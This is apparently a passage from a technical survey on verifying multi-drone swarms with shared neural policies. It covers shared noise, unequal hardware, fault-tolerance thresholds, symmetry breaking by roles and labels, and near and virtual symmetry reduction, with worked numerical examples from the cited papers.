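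An argument for independence therefore has to start with the causes of failure that drones share. Suppose glare occurs on 1 per cent of flights, and each drone fails with probability 0.01 when there is glare and never fails otherwise. The average failure probability is still 0.0001, but about 1 per cent of flights now have a failure, and those flights lose ten drones on average. An engineer who adds the glare to the model's state can analyse flights with and without it separately, but must still show that, given the glare, one drone's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

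Carmona and Laurière call such shared influences "common noise" and note that they keep agents correlated even in an infinite population. The distribution μₜ is then random, so a verifier has to follow it for each possible history of gusts or glare. *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a 1/√N bound on the approximation error for agents that share a global state of this kind, and the error does not depend on how many values that state can take. The bound applies to the average reward, so it does not limit how many drones a single gust can bring down.

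## Sensor noise and unequal hardware

Two drones with the same network don't fly identically, because their sensors make random errors and their motors wear at different rates. Random errors often leave permutation symmetry intact, but a lasting difference between two drones breaks it. A verifier can repair the symmetry and still use it, but the analysis then becomes less precise or requires more computation.

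### Which differences break a symmetry

Suppose every drone's rangefinder makes independent random errors with the same distribution. On one flight, drone A's readings are 6 centimetres too long and drone B's are 2 centimetres too short, so the two would behave differently in the same place. But a flight with the two errors exchanged is exactly as likely. In symbols,

P(πx′ | πx) = P(x′ | x)

for every relabelling π, where P(x′ | x) is the probability that joint state x′ follows joint state x. A verifier that computes probabilities can therefore still merge relabelled states, even though hardly any single flight looks symmetric. The errors don't have to be independent. Gusts that hit neighbouring drones together are harmless too, as long as relabelling the drones leaves the joint probabilities unchanged.

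Often an engineer knows only the maximum sensor error, such as 10 centimetres. If this maximum is the same for all drones, the set of possible next states is symmetric, and so is the reachable set. Both sets stay symmetric even if drone A's errors are usually about 2 centimetres and drone B's about 8, but the probabilities do not. The engineer can therefore treat A and B as interchangeable when proving that no two drones can ever collide, but not when calculating how likely a collision is.

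A rangefinder that always reads 5 per cent too long breaks permutation symmetry if only some drones have it. At 20 metres, its error is one metre. If B has this rangefinder and A does not, B will brake later in A's old place than A did when the two swap positions. Wear and damage break the symmetry for the same reason.

The symmetry returns if the verifier includes the calibration error in each drone's local state and allows every drone the same range of errors. Relabelling then moves the error along with the position and velocity. The resulting model describes a fleet whose errors nobody has measured, but it is much larger. On the coarse grid from the first section, ten drones with 400 local states each have 3.2 × 10¹⁹ merged states. Allowing five possible calibration errors per drone raises this to about 3 × 10²⁶, more than the original model had before merging.

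Wind that varies by location breaks geometric symmetry but not permutation symmetry. A leg beside a ridge has stronger gusts than an otherwise identical leg over open ground, so a reachtube for one may not be valid for the other. Sibai and colleagues acknowledge that real vehicles may not be exactly symmetric because of unmodeled uncertainties, and leave this problem to future work.

| Difference | Permutation symmetry | Geometric symmetry |
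|---|---|---|
| Random errors with the same distribution for every drone | Holds for probabilities | Holds if the errors don't depend on place or direction |
| Unknown errors with the same limit for every drone | Holds for reachable sets | Holds if the limit doesn't depend on place or direction |
| Miscalibration, wear or damage of particular drones | Broken | Usually holds, because the defect moves with the drone |
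| Wind that varies from place to place | Holds | Broken |

### Giving every drone the largest error

The simplest fix is to assume that every drone is as bad as the worst one. In the earlier stability certificate example, drones with noise of at most 0.1 m stay within 0.5 m of their planned positions. If wear doubles one drone's noise to 0.2 m, the verifier can assume 0.2 m for all of them. The common bound B must then satisfy B = 0.8B + 0.2, so it rises to 1.0 m. The string stability bound of Zhou and colleagues already makes this assumption, because the only disturbance it includes is the largest one anywhere in the swarm.

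Treating the drones separately gives tighter bounds. For two drones that react only to each other, let a be the bound for the worn drone and b the bound for the healthy one:

a = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2

b = 0.5b + 0.3a + 0.1

The solution is a = 0.81 m and b = 0.69 m. To rule out a collision, the planned positions must then be at least 1.5 m plus the width of a drone apart, whereas the common bound requires 2 m plus that width.

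The common bound is even more wasteful in a large formation. Suppose the drones fly in a long line, and each reacts to the average deviation of the drone in front and the one behind. The worn drone then stays within 0.75 m, its neighbours within 0.58 m, and the next drones within 0.53 m. The excess over 0.5 m shrinks to a third with each place away from the worn drone, so distant drones are almost unaffected, but the common bound would still double their spacing.

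Separate bounds require more checks. Twelve identical drones in a ring form one class. If one drone is worn, there are seven classes: one for the worn drone and one for each distance, from one to six places, that another drone can be from it. If the verifier merges joint states and the other eleven drones are interchangeable, the maximum reduction falls by a factor of 12, from 12! to 11!. If all twelve drones differ, the verifier can't merge any joint states.

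The same choice arises with wind. If we assume the strongest gusts everywhere, all equal legs can share one reachtube again, but the tube is wider than necessary for most legs. Sorting the legs into sheltered and exposed groups takes two reachtube calculations but keeps the tube for the sheltered legs narrow.

A verifier can also treat small differences between drones as errors in a shared model. Zhou and colleagues allow for errors in their learned physics model by subtracting a margin from the right-hand side of the certificate inequality. As printed, this condition can't hold when all drones are at their planned states and nothing disturbs them, because the certificate's next value would have to be negative. Counting the mismatch as extra noise avoids this problem. In the half-metre example, a mismatch of up to 1 cm per step adds 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 m to the bound.

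### Bounding the difference from an ideal swarm

Another repair is to verify an ideal swarm of identical drones and then bound how much the real swarm can differ from it. Suppose that in every state of the swarm, replacing a real drone with an ideal one changes the probability of any outcome of that drone's next step by at most ε. If the drones' random errors within a step are independent, the probability of any event within T steps differs between the real and ideal swarms by at most nTε, where n is the number of drones.

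To see why, we can start the real and ideal swarms in the same state and link their random errors so that each real drone makes the same move as its ideal counterpart as often as possible. While the two swarms are in the same state, each pair makes different moves with probability at most ε per step. By the union bound, the probability that any of the *n* pairs differs in any of the T steps is at most nTε. If no pair ever differs, the two flights are identical, so the event happens in both or in neither.

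For 20 drones, 100 steps and ε = 0.00001, the bound is 0.02. If the ideal swarm has a collision probability of at most 0.5 per cent, the real swarm's is at most 2.5 per cent. At ten steps a second, 100 steps last only ten seconds. For a ten-minute flight, the bound is 1.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is tighter if only some drones are unequal. With one unequal drone, the 100-step bound falls from 0.02 to 0.001.

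This repair suits rare faults better than small permanent offsets. Suppose the random error in each step follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and a strong motor always carries one drone slightly too far. To keep ε below 0.00001, the offset has to be less than about 0.0025 mm. If the model has no random errors, any offset gives ε = 1, and the bound is useless.

Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar measure for large populations in which each agent pursues its own reward. They build the symmetric model from the unequal agents by averaging each agent's behaviour over all orderings of the others, then averaging the results over all agents. They define α as the largest difference, summed over all next states, between any agent's transition probabilities and the averaged ones, and β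 as the largest difference in rewards.

Yardim and He then solve the symmetric model for an equilibrium, a policy that no agent can improve on by deviating alone. They prove that if the real agents all use this policy, each can gain at most on the order of 1/√N + α + β by deviating alone, for a fixed number of steps H. As H increases, the β term grows in proportion to H. The α term grows at least as fast as H², and exponentially if deviations in the population grow from step to step.

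The guarantee can be very loose. One test simulated an epidemic with 1,000 agents over 20 steps, with α and β both about 0.1. Without its constant, the α term is at least 0.1 × 20² = 40, but an agent's total reward cannot exceed 20. Training still quickly found a policy that left the agents little to gain by deviating. The result is only indirectly useful to a verifier because it concerns incentives, and agents can still collide under a policy that none of them would gain by abandoning.

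### Checking only the extreme hardware

Zhou and colleagues prove a theorem that allows one certificate to cover a whole range of hardware. It requires the next state to depend linearly on the hardware parameters:

next state = χ₁Φ₁ + … + χₚΦₚ

The χ's are parameters such as motor strength. The Φ's are fixed functions of the agent's state, its neighbours' states and the disturbance. The certificate V must also be convex, meaning that its value at a weighted average of two states is never above the same weighted average of its values at those states. Then, if the certificate inequality holds at every corner of the parameter range with the same gains, it holds everywhere inside the range.

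For example, suppose the motors have between 90 and 110 per cent of their nominal strength. From some state, the weakest motor would leave the drone 0.5 m/s too fast after the next step, and the strongest would leave it 0.1 m/s too fast. A motor of nominal strength would leave it 0.3 m/s too fast, the midpoint. Because V is convex, V(0.3) is at most the average of V(0.5) and V(0.1). The inequality limits both values by the same number, which depends on the current state and the disturbance but not on the motor, so their average, and therefore V(0.3), is also within the limit.

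The theorem assigns one set of parameters to the whole system, but its proof treats each agent separately, so the theorem should also cover a swarm in which every drone has different motors. One representative can then be verified in place of drones that are only roughly alike, with one check for each combination of minimum and maximum parameter values. Three independent parameters require 8 checks and ten require 1,024, however many drones there are.

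The certificate needs a special architecture to meet the convexity condition, because an ordinary ReLU network is generally not convex. Mass can satisfy the linearity condition if the verifier uses 1/mass as the parameter, because acceleration is thrust divided by mass. Sensor calibration usually can't, because a miscalibrated sensor changes the network's input, and the action does not vary linearly with that input. The version of the theorem for systems with a controller also assumes that the action does not depend on the hardware parameters. The theorem can therefore cover differences in motors, mass and drag, but sensor errors need another method, such as a common bound.

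Zhou and colleagues also suggest a way to approve new hardware. They would learn a neural model of the physics in which only the last layer's weights differ between vehicles, then verify the corners of the smallest convex region that contains all the known weights. A new vehicle whose weights lie in that region would need no further check. However, this approach needs data from many vehicles. A last layer with 64 inputs and six outputs has 384 weights, so the region has no volume unless it has at least 385 corners. With fewer than 385 vehicles to learn from, a new one will almost certainly fall outside the region. The published experiments test neither this procedure nor the theorem.

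### How many faulty robots a swarm can tolerate

Damaged drones may behave too differently for any of these repairs to work. A verifier can then try to find what share of the swarm can be faulty without causing the healthy drones to fail.

*Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, the 2015 work on emergence thresholds, assumed that all robots were healthy. Two years later, Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* added a second template for faulty robots. A faulty robot can do everything a healthy one can, but at any step one of its variables may also take a wrong value or get stuck. Before the mission begins, a starting phase makes one robot in every λ faulty. The verifier can then check swarms of all sizes at once for that proportion of faulty robots.

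Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to the Alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep robots within radio range of each other. The robots moved on a 5 × 5 grid whose opposite edges are joined. Faulty robots could turn the wrong way, miscount their neighbours or fail to change how they were moving. They checked whether every healthy robot knows it will keep regaining contact with the others. This property held when one robot in four was faulty and failed when one in three was. They conclude that the algorithm tolerates any share of faulty robots below 33 per cent, but these two checks don't settle whether it tolerates shares between 25 and 33 per cent.

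Antuña and colleagues had found that three healthy robots can lose contact forever on a grid of this size. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Kouvaros and Lomuscio assume that the robots start out connected and together facing every direction.

Testing one share of faulty robots after another takes a lot of computation. *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) computes the smallest harmful share directly. Its procedure treats every robot as potentially faulty. It works backwards from the violations and labels each state with the smallest share of faulty robots that can lead to a violation from there. If a state has several possible successors, the one that needs the fewest faults determines the label. The procedure repeats this for every swarm size up to a chosen maximum and keeps the smallest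 result.

| System | Largest swarm checked | Smallest harmful share found | Shares proved harmless | Time | Time when testing one share after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains sharing a tunnel | 3 | 33% | None above zero | 1 s | 1 s |
| Robots carrying an object together | 2 | 50% | None above zero | 16 s | 36 s |
| Alpha algorithm | 4 | 33% | Below about 8% | 986 s | 1,980 s |

The two larger gains are both about twofold, although Kouvaros and colleagues describe them as an order of magnitude. The theorem guarantees each harmful share only to within 1/d, where the whole number d sets the precision, and in these tests d was the same as the largest swarm checked. For the carrying robots, d was 2, so the guarantee covers only shares below 50 − 50 = 0 per cent. The calculation shows that one faulty robot out of two can spoil the task, but it does not show that a swarm of 100 could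 cope with 49 faulty ones. One stuck train among three is enough to cause a violation, and one among a hundred could probably do the same if most of the trains stay outside the tunnel, which would make the harmful share 1 per cent.

Dividing the swarm into healthy and faulty robots also reduces the benefit of merging states. If three particular drones out of twelve are faulty, merging can shrink the state space by a factor of at most 9! × 3! instead of 12!, a limit 220 times lower. If any three could be faulty, the starting states include all 220 ways of choosing them, so the full symmetry is restored.

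Random faults can preserve the symmetry in the same way. In *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2020), Lomuscio and Pirovano let each robot become faulty with the same probability at the start. Whether a robot is faulty is then part of its local state, so one template describes both healthy and faulty robots. To their earlier foraging example, they added a fault that makes a robot drop its food with a certain probability whenever it moves. The abstract model for any number of robots had 2 million states and took about 400 seconds to build and 5 seconds to check.

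The more likely the robots were to drop food, the less likely they were to bring home two units in a given time. Lomuscio and Pirovano conclude that even faulty swarms can succeed with high probability if they have enough time. However, they computed upper limits on the probability of success, and they would need a lower limit to show that success is likely.

All these robots follow hand-written rules. Adding faults to the 2024 method for agents that share a neural network would be harder. Its abstract model records only which local states are occupied, so it could include faulty agents but could not limit their share of the swarm.

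### Noise on one agent and noise on all

Experiments can show how much these differences matter for trained policies. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks, six of them with simulated quadrotors. They trained teams without disturbances, then altered the agents' observations or actions, either at random or in ways chosen to do harm. In some tests they applied a small disturbance of strength 0.1 to every agent, and in others they applied one of strength 0.2 to a single agent.

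Disturbing all agents equally preserves permutation symmetry, but disturbing only one breaks it. Teams that coped well with one kind of disturbance did not reliably cope with the other. Li and colleagues call performance under the two kinds uncorrelated, although their statistical test seems to show only that the correlation is weaker than between disturbances of the same kind. Either way, good results with equally noisy sensors don't show that a swarm can cope with one very noisy sensor. Similarly, a proof that assumes every drone's sensor error is at most 0.1 doesn't apply once one drone's error reaches 0.2.

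Li and colleagues also compared teams with and without parameter sharing. Sharing lowered the average reward across all tasks, with or without disturbances. But some tasks had very unequal agents, such as different nodes of a power grid, which need different strategies. In a further analysis, they found that sharing helped when the agents were alike, and they recommend it for such teams. These are also the teams for which a verifier can use permutation symmetry.

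The study measured rewards, so it can't show how often quadrotors would collide. It also tested changes in physical properties such as mass by drawing 50 random combinations and reporting the worst result. Random combinations rarely include the extremes that a verifier would check under Zhou and colleagues' theorem. If three properties vary independently and evenly, only one combination in a thousand has all three in the outermost tenth of their ranges, so a sample of 50 has about a 5 per cent chance of including one.

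## Roles, agent labels and leaders

Worn motors break a swarm's symmetry by accident, but designers also break it on purpose by assigning roles, which make agents behave differently. A swarm may need one drone to relay radio messages while the others search, or a leader to pick the next search area. Designers often make roles possible by adding an agent label to each drone's input, as *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does with a shared network. Without a label or some other difference, identical drones can't divide up some tasks, however long they train.

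### Two drones that cannot decide who goes first

Suppose drones A and B fly towards each other at the same height and speed. A gap halfway between them lets only one drone through at a time. Both drones run the same network, without randomness or labels, and have the same memory. Rotating the scene half a turn about the gap puts each drone where the other was, so swapping the labels A and B then restores the original state.

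Let g be this combined transformation and F one step of the closed loop. The starting state x satisfies gx = x. If the loop has both the geometric and the permutation symmetry, then F(gx) = gF(x), and so

gF(x) = F(gx) = F(x)

The next state is therefore also unchanged by g, and by the same argument so is every later state. The two drones are always at the same height and the same distance from the gap, so they either enter it at the same moment from opposite sides or both wait.

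In an open field this does no harm, because both drones can swerve to their own right and pass each other. But one can't climb while the other dives. If the network is also mirror symmetric, they can't swerve either. Reflecting the scene in the vertical plane through their flight path changes nothing, so neither drone can leave that plane. They can only stop, back off or change height together. Building in every available symmetry may therefore remove the one manoeuvre that would get them past each other.

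Computer scientists have known about this problem since 1980, when Dana Angluin proved that identical processes in a ring cannot elect a leader. The lecture notes *Leader election* describe her result. Another set of notes, also titled *Leader Election*, gives the proof for processes that act in rounds. The processes all start in the same state, so in each round they send and receive the same messages and compute the same new state, and if one declares itself leader, they all do. This is true even if they know the size of the ring. In a star-shaped network, the hub can become the leader because it has more neighbours than any other process.

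*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) makes the same point about trained networks. When observations are symmetric, a shared deterministic policy gives all agents the same output, and a training update that improves one agent's strategy changes the others in the same way. Random choices can break the tie. If each drone tosses a coin to decide whether to claim the gap, and they toss again when both or neither claim it, the chance that they are still tied after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Sensor noise can break ties too, but a verifier given only the maximum error must allow for both drones having the same error, so it can't prove that either ever gets through.

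Drones can break a tie by tossing coins, which preserves the permutation symmetry of the probabilities as long as every drone uses the same kind of coin. Giving the drones labels is certain to break the tie, but it destroys the symmetry.

### What sharing one network can cost

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme example of the cost of parameter sharing. An even number of agents, *n*, each choose 0 or 1 once. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can always earn 1. If they share a policy that chooses 1 with probability p, the expected reward is

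2 × pⁿᐟ² × (1 − p)ⁿᐟ²

This is largest at p = ½, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. Two agents earn half the possible reward, and twelve earn about 0.05 per cent.

The loss is this large because the reward depends on which agents are in the first half, and the policy's input doesn't include that. If any even split counted, the task would be symmetric, and twelve agents tossing coins would succeed 924 times in 4,096, or 23 per cent of the time. In the original task, a shared network with a label in its input could earn the full reward.

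Labels don't always work so well in training. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, compared four arrangements. In one set of tasks, agents must move to the landmark of their own colour but can't see what colour they are. In another, warehouse robots earn rewards only for delivering shelves of a particular colour. The last is a battle in the computer game StarCraft. These are the best average total rewards, where higher is better:

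| Task | Separate networks | One network | One network with labels | One network per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 agents, three colours | −190 | −612 | −221 | −180 |
| 30 agents, five colours, different sensors | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
| 16 warehouse robots, two types | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| 10 StarCraft units, three types | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

The plain shared network could not succeed in the colour tasks because its input doesn't reveal an agent's colour. The shared network with labels had all the information it needed but still did much worse than separate networks when there were five colours. Making the network larger as the number of colours grew did not fix this, so Christianos and colleagues suspect that agents with different goals interfere with one another's learning. In the warehouse and StarCraft tasks, however, separate networks did worst, so sharing can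 also help a great deal.

Their own method groups agents before training the policies. It records what happens when the agents act at random, learns a short code for each agent that helps predict its next observation and reward, and puts agents with similar codes in the same group. This gives a verifier a few classes of interchangeable agents. But Christianos and colleagues point out that it can't separate agents that have the same abilities and rewards but need to take different roles, such as the two drones at the gap.

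More recent results are also mixed. In *Prism* (2026), one shared network performs better than separate networks in StarCraft battles, but worse when the agents control different body parts of one robot. For agents that jointly design RNA molecules, *CocoRNA* (2026) reports only a slight loss from sharing. *HyperMARL* (2024) attributes the trouble with labels to conflicts between agents' training updates, and finds that mixing labels with observations worsens these conflicts. Its remedy uses a second network to generate weights for each agent, and it worked for up to 30 agents. But the agents then run different policies, so a verifier can't treat them as interchangeable. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) regroups agents during training according to how much they differ, so a verifier has to wait until the groups are final.

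Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, work out which rewards favour specialists. Suppose four drones divide their effort among four targets. Each target's score is the largest effort that any drone devotes to it, and the team's reward is the lowest of the four scores. If all drones must divide their effort in the same way, the best they can do is give each target a quarter of their effort, which earns 0.25. If each drone devotes all its effort to a different target, they earn 1. But if a target's score is the drones' average effort, specialising earns 0.25, the same as dividing effort evenly.

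In their simulations of robots moving towards goals, separate networks lost their advantage once robots with a shared network could sense each other well enough. The robots sharing a network ran the same policy but behaved differently because they were in different places. This is the best outcome for a verifier, since the robots specialise without labels and permutation symmetry can still hold. Only ties like the one at the gap need another solution.

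### What roles cost the verifier

For twelve drones with ten local states each, the counting formula from the proofs of merging gives 293,930 states if all the drones are interchangeable. Roles and labels raise this number:

| Differences between the drones | States after merging | Pairs to check for collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 293,930 | 1 |
| One fixed leader | 1,679,600 | 2 |
| Three fixed roles, four drones in each | 366 million | 6 |
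| Any drone can take any of three roles | 7.9 billion | 1 |
| A different label for each drone | 10¹² | 66 |

With fixed roles, the verifier can merge only states that differ by swapping agents within a role. For a group of four drones with ten local states, there are C(13, 4) = 715 possible sets of counts of how many drones are in each state. Three such groups have 715³, or about 366 million, combinations.

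If any drone can take any role, the role becomes part of its local state. Each drone then has 10 × 3 = 30 local states, and the system keeps full permutation symmetry. This leaves C(41, 12), or about 7.9 billion, counts, compared with 5 × 10¹⁷ joint states before merging. The number is larger than for fixed roles because it covers all 91 ways of dividing twelve drones among three roles, including all twelve as scouts. If the rules always keep four drones in each role, the number falls to 366 million, the same as for fixed roles, so letting drones exchange roles adds no merged states.

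The rule that assigns roles must also not depend on labels. "The drone closest to the base becomes the relay" meets this requirement if the verifier allows any of the tied drones to be chosen in a tie. "If the leader is shot down, the drone with the lowest serial number takes over" does not, because the serial numbers determine the order of succession. The property being verified must also refer to roles instead of labels, as in "the leader never leaves the corridor".

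Labels can also prevent a swarm from changing size. The usual label is a list with one entry per agent, all zeros except for a single 1. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) notes that such labels make training much steadier but tie the size of the network's input to the number of agents in training. A role input avoids this because three roles need only three entries, however many drones there are.

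### When two agents are of the same type

An engineer may also want to know, before training anything, which agents a task allows to be interchangeable. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, define types of agent for this purpose. They consider exchanges that permute the agents and may also rename states, actions and observations. To evaluate a joint policy π, they compute each agent's expected total reward from every state and every history of actions and observations. An exchange g is a symmetry if

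E(g·π) = g·E(π) for every joint policy π

where E is the evaluation. In words, exchanging the agents' policies and then evaluating them gives the same values as evaluating them first and then exchanging the values. Two agents have the same type if some symmetry of this kind turns one into the other.

Agents that share a reward can still have different types. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive the first agent's choice as their reward. Only the first agent's choice affects the reward, so the two agents have different types.

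An exchange is a symmetry if it preserves the model's next-state probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards. Wang and Lawry prove this by working backwards from the end, where all remaining rewards are zero. If the values match at one step, these conditions make them match at the step before.

Two agents can still have the same type if exchanging them does not preserve every component of the model. In their counterexample, the next state is L, M or H, which add 0, 1 and 2 to the reward. If agent 1 chooses 0 and agent 2 chooses 1, each state has probability 1/3. If they swap choices, the probabilities become 5/12, 1/6 and 5/12. This changes the model, but the expected contribution to the reward is 1 in both cases. The overall observation probabilities also stay the same, because the observation probabilities in L and H differ from those in M in opposite directions, and the differences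 cancel out. Every policy therefore keeps its value under the exchange, so the agents have the same type.

This weaker condition isn't enough to verify safety. If M stood for "too close to another drone", the exchange would halve the probability of getting too close without changing the expected reward. Wang and Lawry acknowledge that such differences can exist even when their definition is satisfied. An engineer could avoid the problem by setting the reward to 1 for the first violation and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The expected reward would then equal the probability of a violation. Otherwise, verification requires the stricter condition on each component.

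A policy can be asymmetric even when the task is perfectly symmetric, as with the rule that agents with even serial numbers climb and those with odd ones dive. The types depend on all possible policies, but a verifier has to check the one that training produced. Conversely, policies that look different can be symmetric. Wang and Lawry describe one agent that turns right when it detects an obstacle on its left, and another that turns left when it detects one on its right. These are the same rule if exchanging the agents also swaps left and right.

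Agents having the same type doesn't mean that every relabelling is allowed. For example, twelve drones in a ring can all have one type even though only 24 relabellings are allowed. Wang and Lawry don't give an algorithm for finding or checking the symmetries, and their theory covers only finite models with a fixed number of steps.

### Merging states in a nearly symmetric swarm

When agents differ in only a few steps, a verifier can sometimes merge states as if the agents were identical. Emerson and Trefler (1999), in *From Asymmetry to Full Symmetry*, use the example of two processes that share a resource, where one process has priority. With drones, this could be a courier and a scout that share a gap and differ only in that the courier goes first if both are waiting.

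When both drones are waiting, swapping their labels doesn't change the state. Only the courier can then enter the gap, but whichever drone entered, one would be in the gap and the other waiting. The real drones can therefore do everything in the quotient model, up to relabelling, and the model has five states instead of eight. Emerson and Trefler call this near symmetry, which requires every relabelled step to be possible too, unless the step starts from a state that no relabelling changes.

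With more drones, that exception is too narrow, because one drone may be far away while a courier and a scout wait. Emerson and Trefler's rough symmetry handles fixed priorities in larger groups. It requires, roughly, that whenever a drone can take a step, the highest-priority drone in the same local state can take it too.

In *Virtual Symmetry Reduction*, Emerson, Havlicek and Trefler (2000) found the most general condition of this kind. They add to the model all the steps needed to make it fully symmetric. The original model is virtually symmetric if, for each added step from a state s to a state t, it already has a step from s to some relabelled version of t. The proof of the quotient theorem requires a step from s into the right orbit, and virtual symmetry guarantees such a step even if the exact relabelled step is missing. Virtual symmetry also covers priorities that change, as on a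 one-lane bridge where traffic in the direction already in use goes first.

Suppose four couriers and eight scouts share the gap, and each drone is away, waiting or in the gap. There are 28,672 joint states. Merging states that differ only by swapping drones of the same role leaves 121. Virtual symmetry lets the verifier also merge states that differ by swapping couriers with scouts, which leaves 25. In larger models, the maximum reduction factor rises from 4! × 8! to 12!, which is 495 times as large.

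Emerson and colleagues also give a simple test for systems in which one agent moves at a time and all the missing steps are of the same kind, such as entering the gap. In every state with missing steps, there must be fewer of them than agents waiting to take them. If five drones are waiting, the priority rule may block up to four. A later paper, *Identification and Counter Abstraction for Full Virtual Symmetry*, gives an efficient way to recognise such systems and combines it with counter abstraction.

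Near, rough and virtual symmetry preserve the same properties as ordinary merging, as long as the property treats all the merged drones alike. Such a property holds in the reduced model exactly when it holds in the full model. A verifier can check that at most one drone is in the gap, or that whenever some drone is waiting, some drone eventually enters. It can't check that couriers go first or that every scout gets through, because the merged states don't record which drones are couriers or scouts. For properties that distinguish between agents, *Symmetry and Reduced Symmetry* presents other algorithms that work on reduced models.

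Emerson and Trefler's sub-symmetry is weaker still, requiring a relabelling to preserve steps only within a part of the model that no path leaves. The reduced model is then reliable only for verifying properties that must hold on all paths. If such a property holds in the reduced model, it also holds in the original, but a violation in the reduced model may be a false alarm.

These methods could in principle cover labels that only break ties. In the exact head-on meeting, rotating the scene by 180 degrees and swapping the labels leaves the starting state unchanged but turns "A climbs and B dives" into "B climbs and A dives". A verifier could therefore merge the two outcomes if the rotation also leaves the property unchanged. Without an exact tie, the rotation changes the starting state, and the labels must not influence what the drones do.

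A ReLU network can't meet this requirement by itself because its output changes continuously with its input. If two labels give the same output at every observation close to a tie, they also give the same output at the tie. The engineer would have to leave the label out of the network and put the tie-breaking rule in separate software. Measurements of a real tie are rarely exactly equal, so that rule would need a tolerance, and the exact symmetry fails again inside that tolerance.
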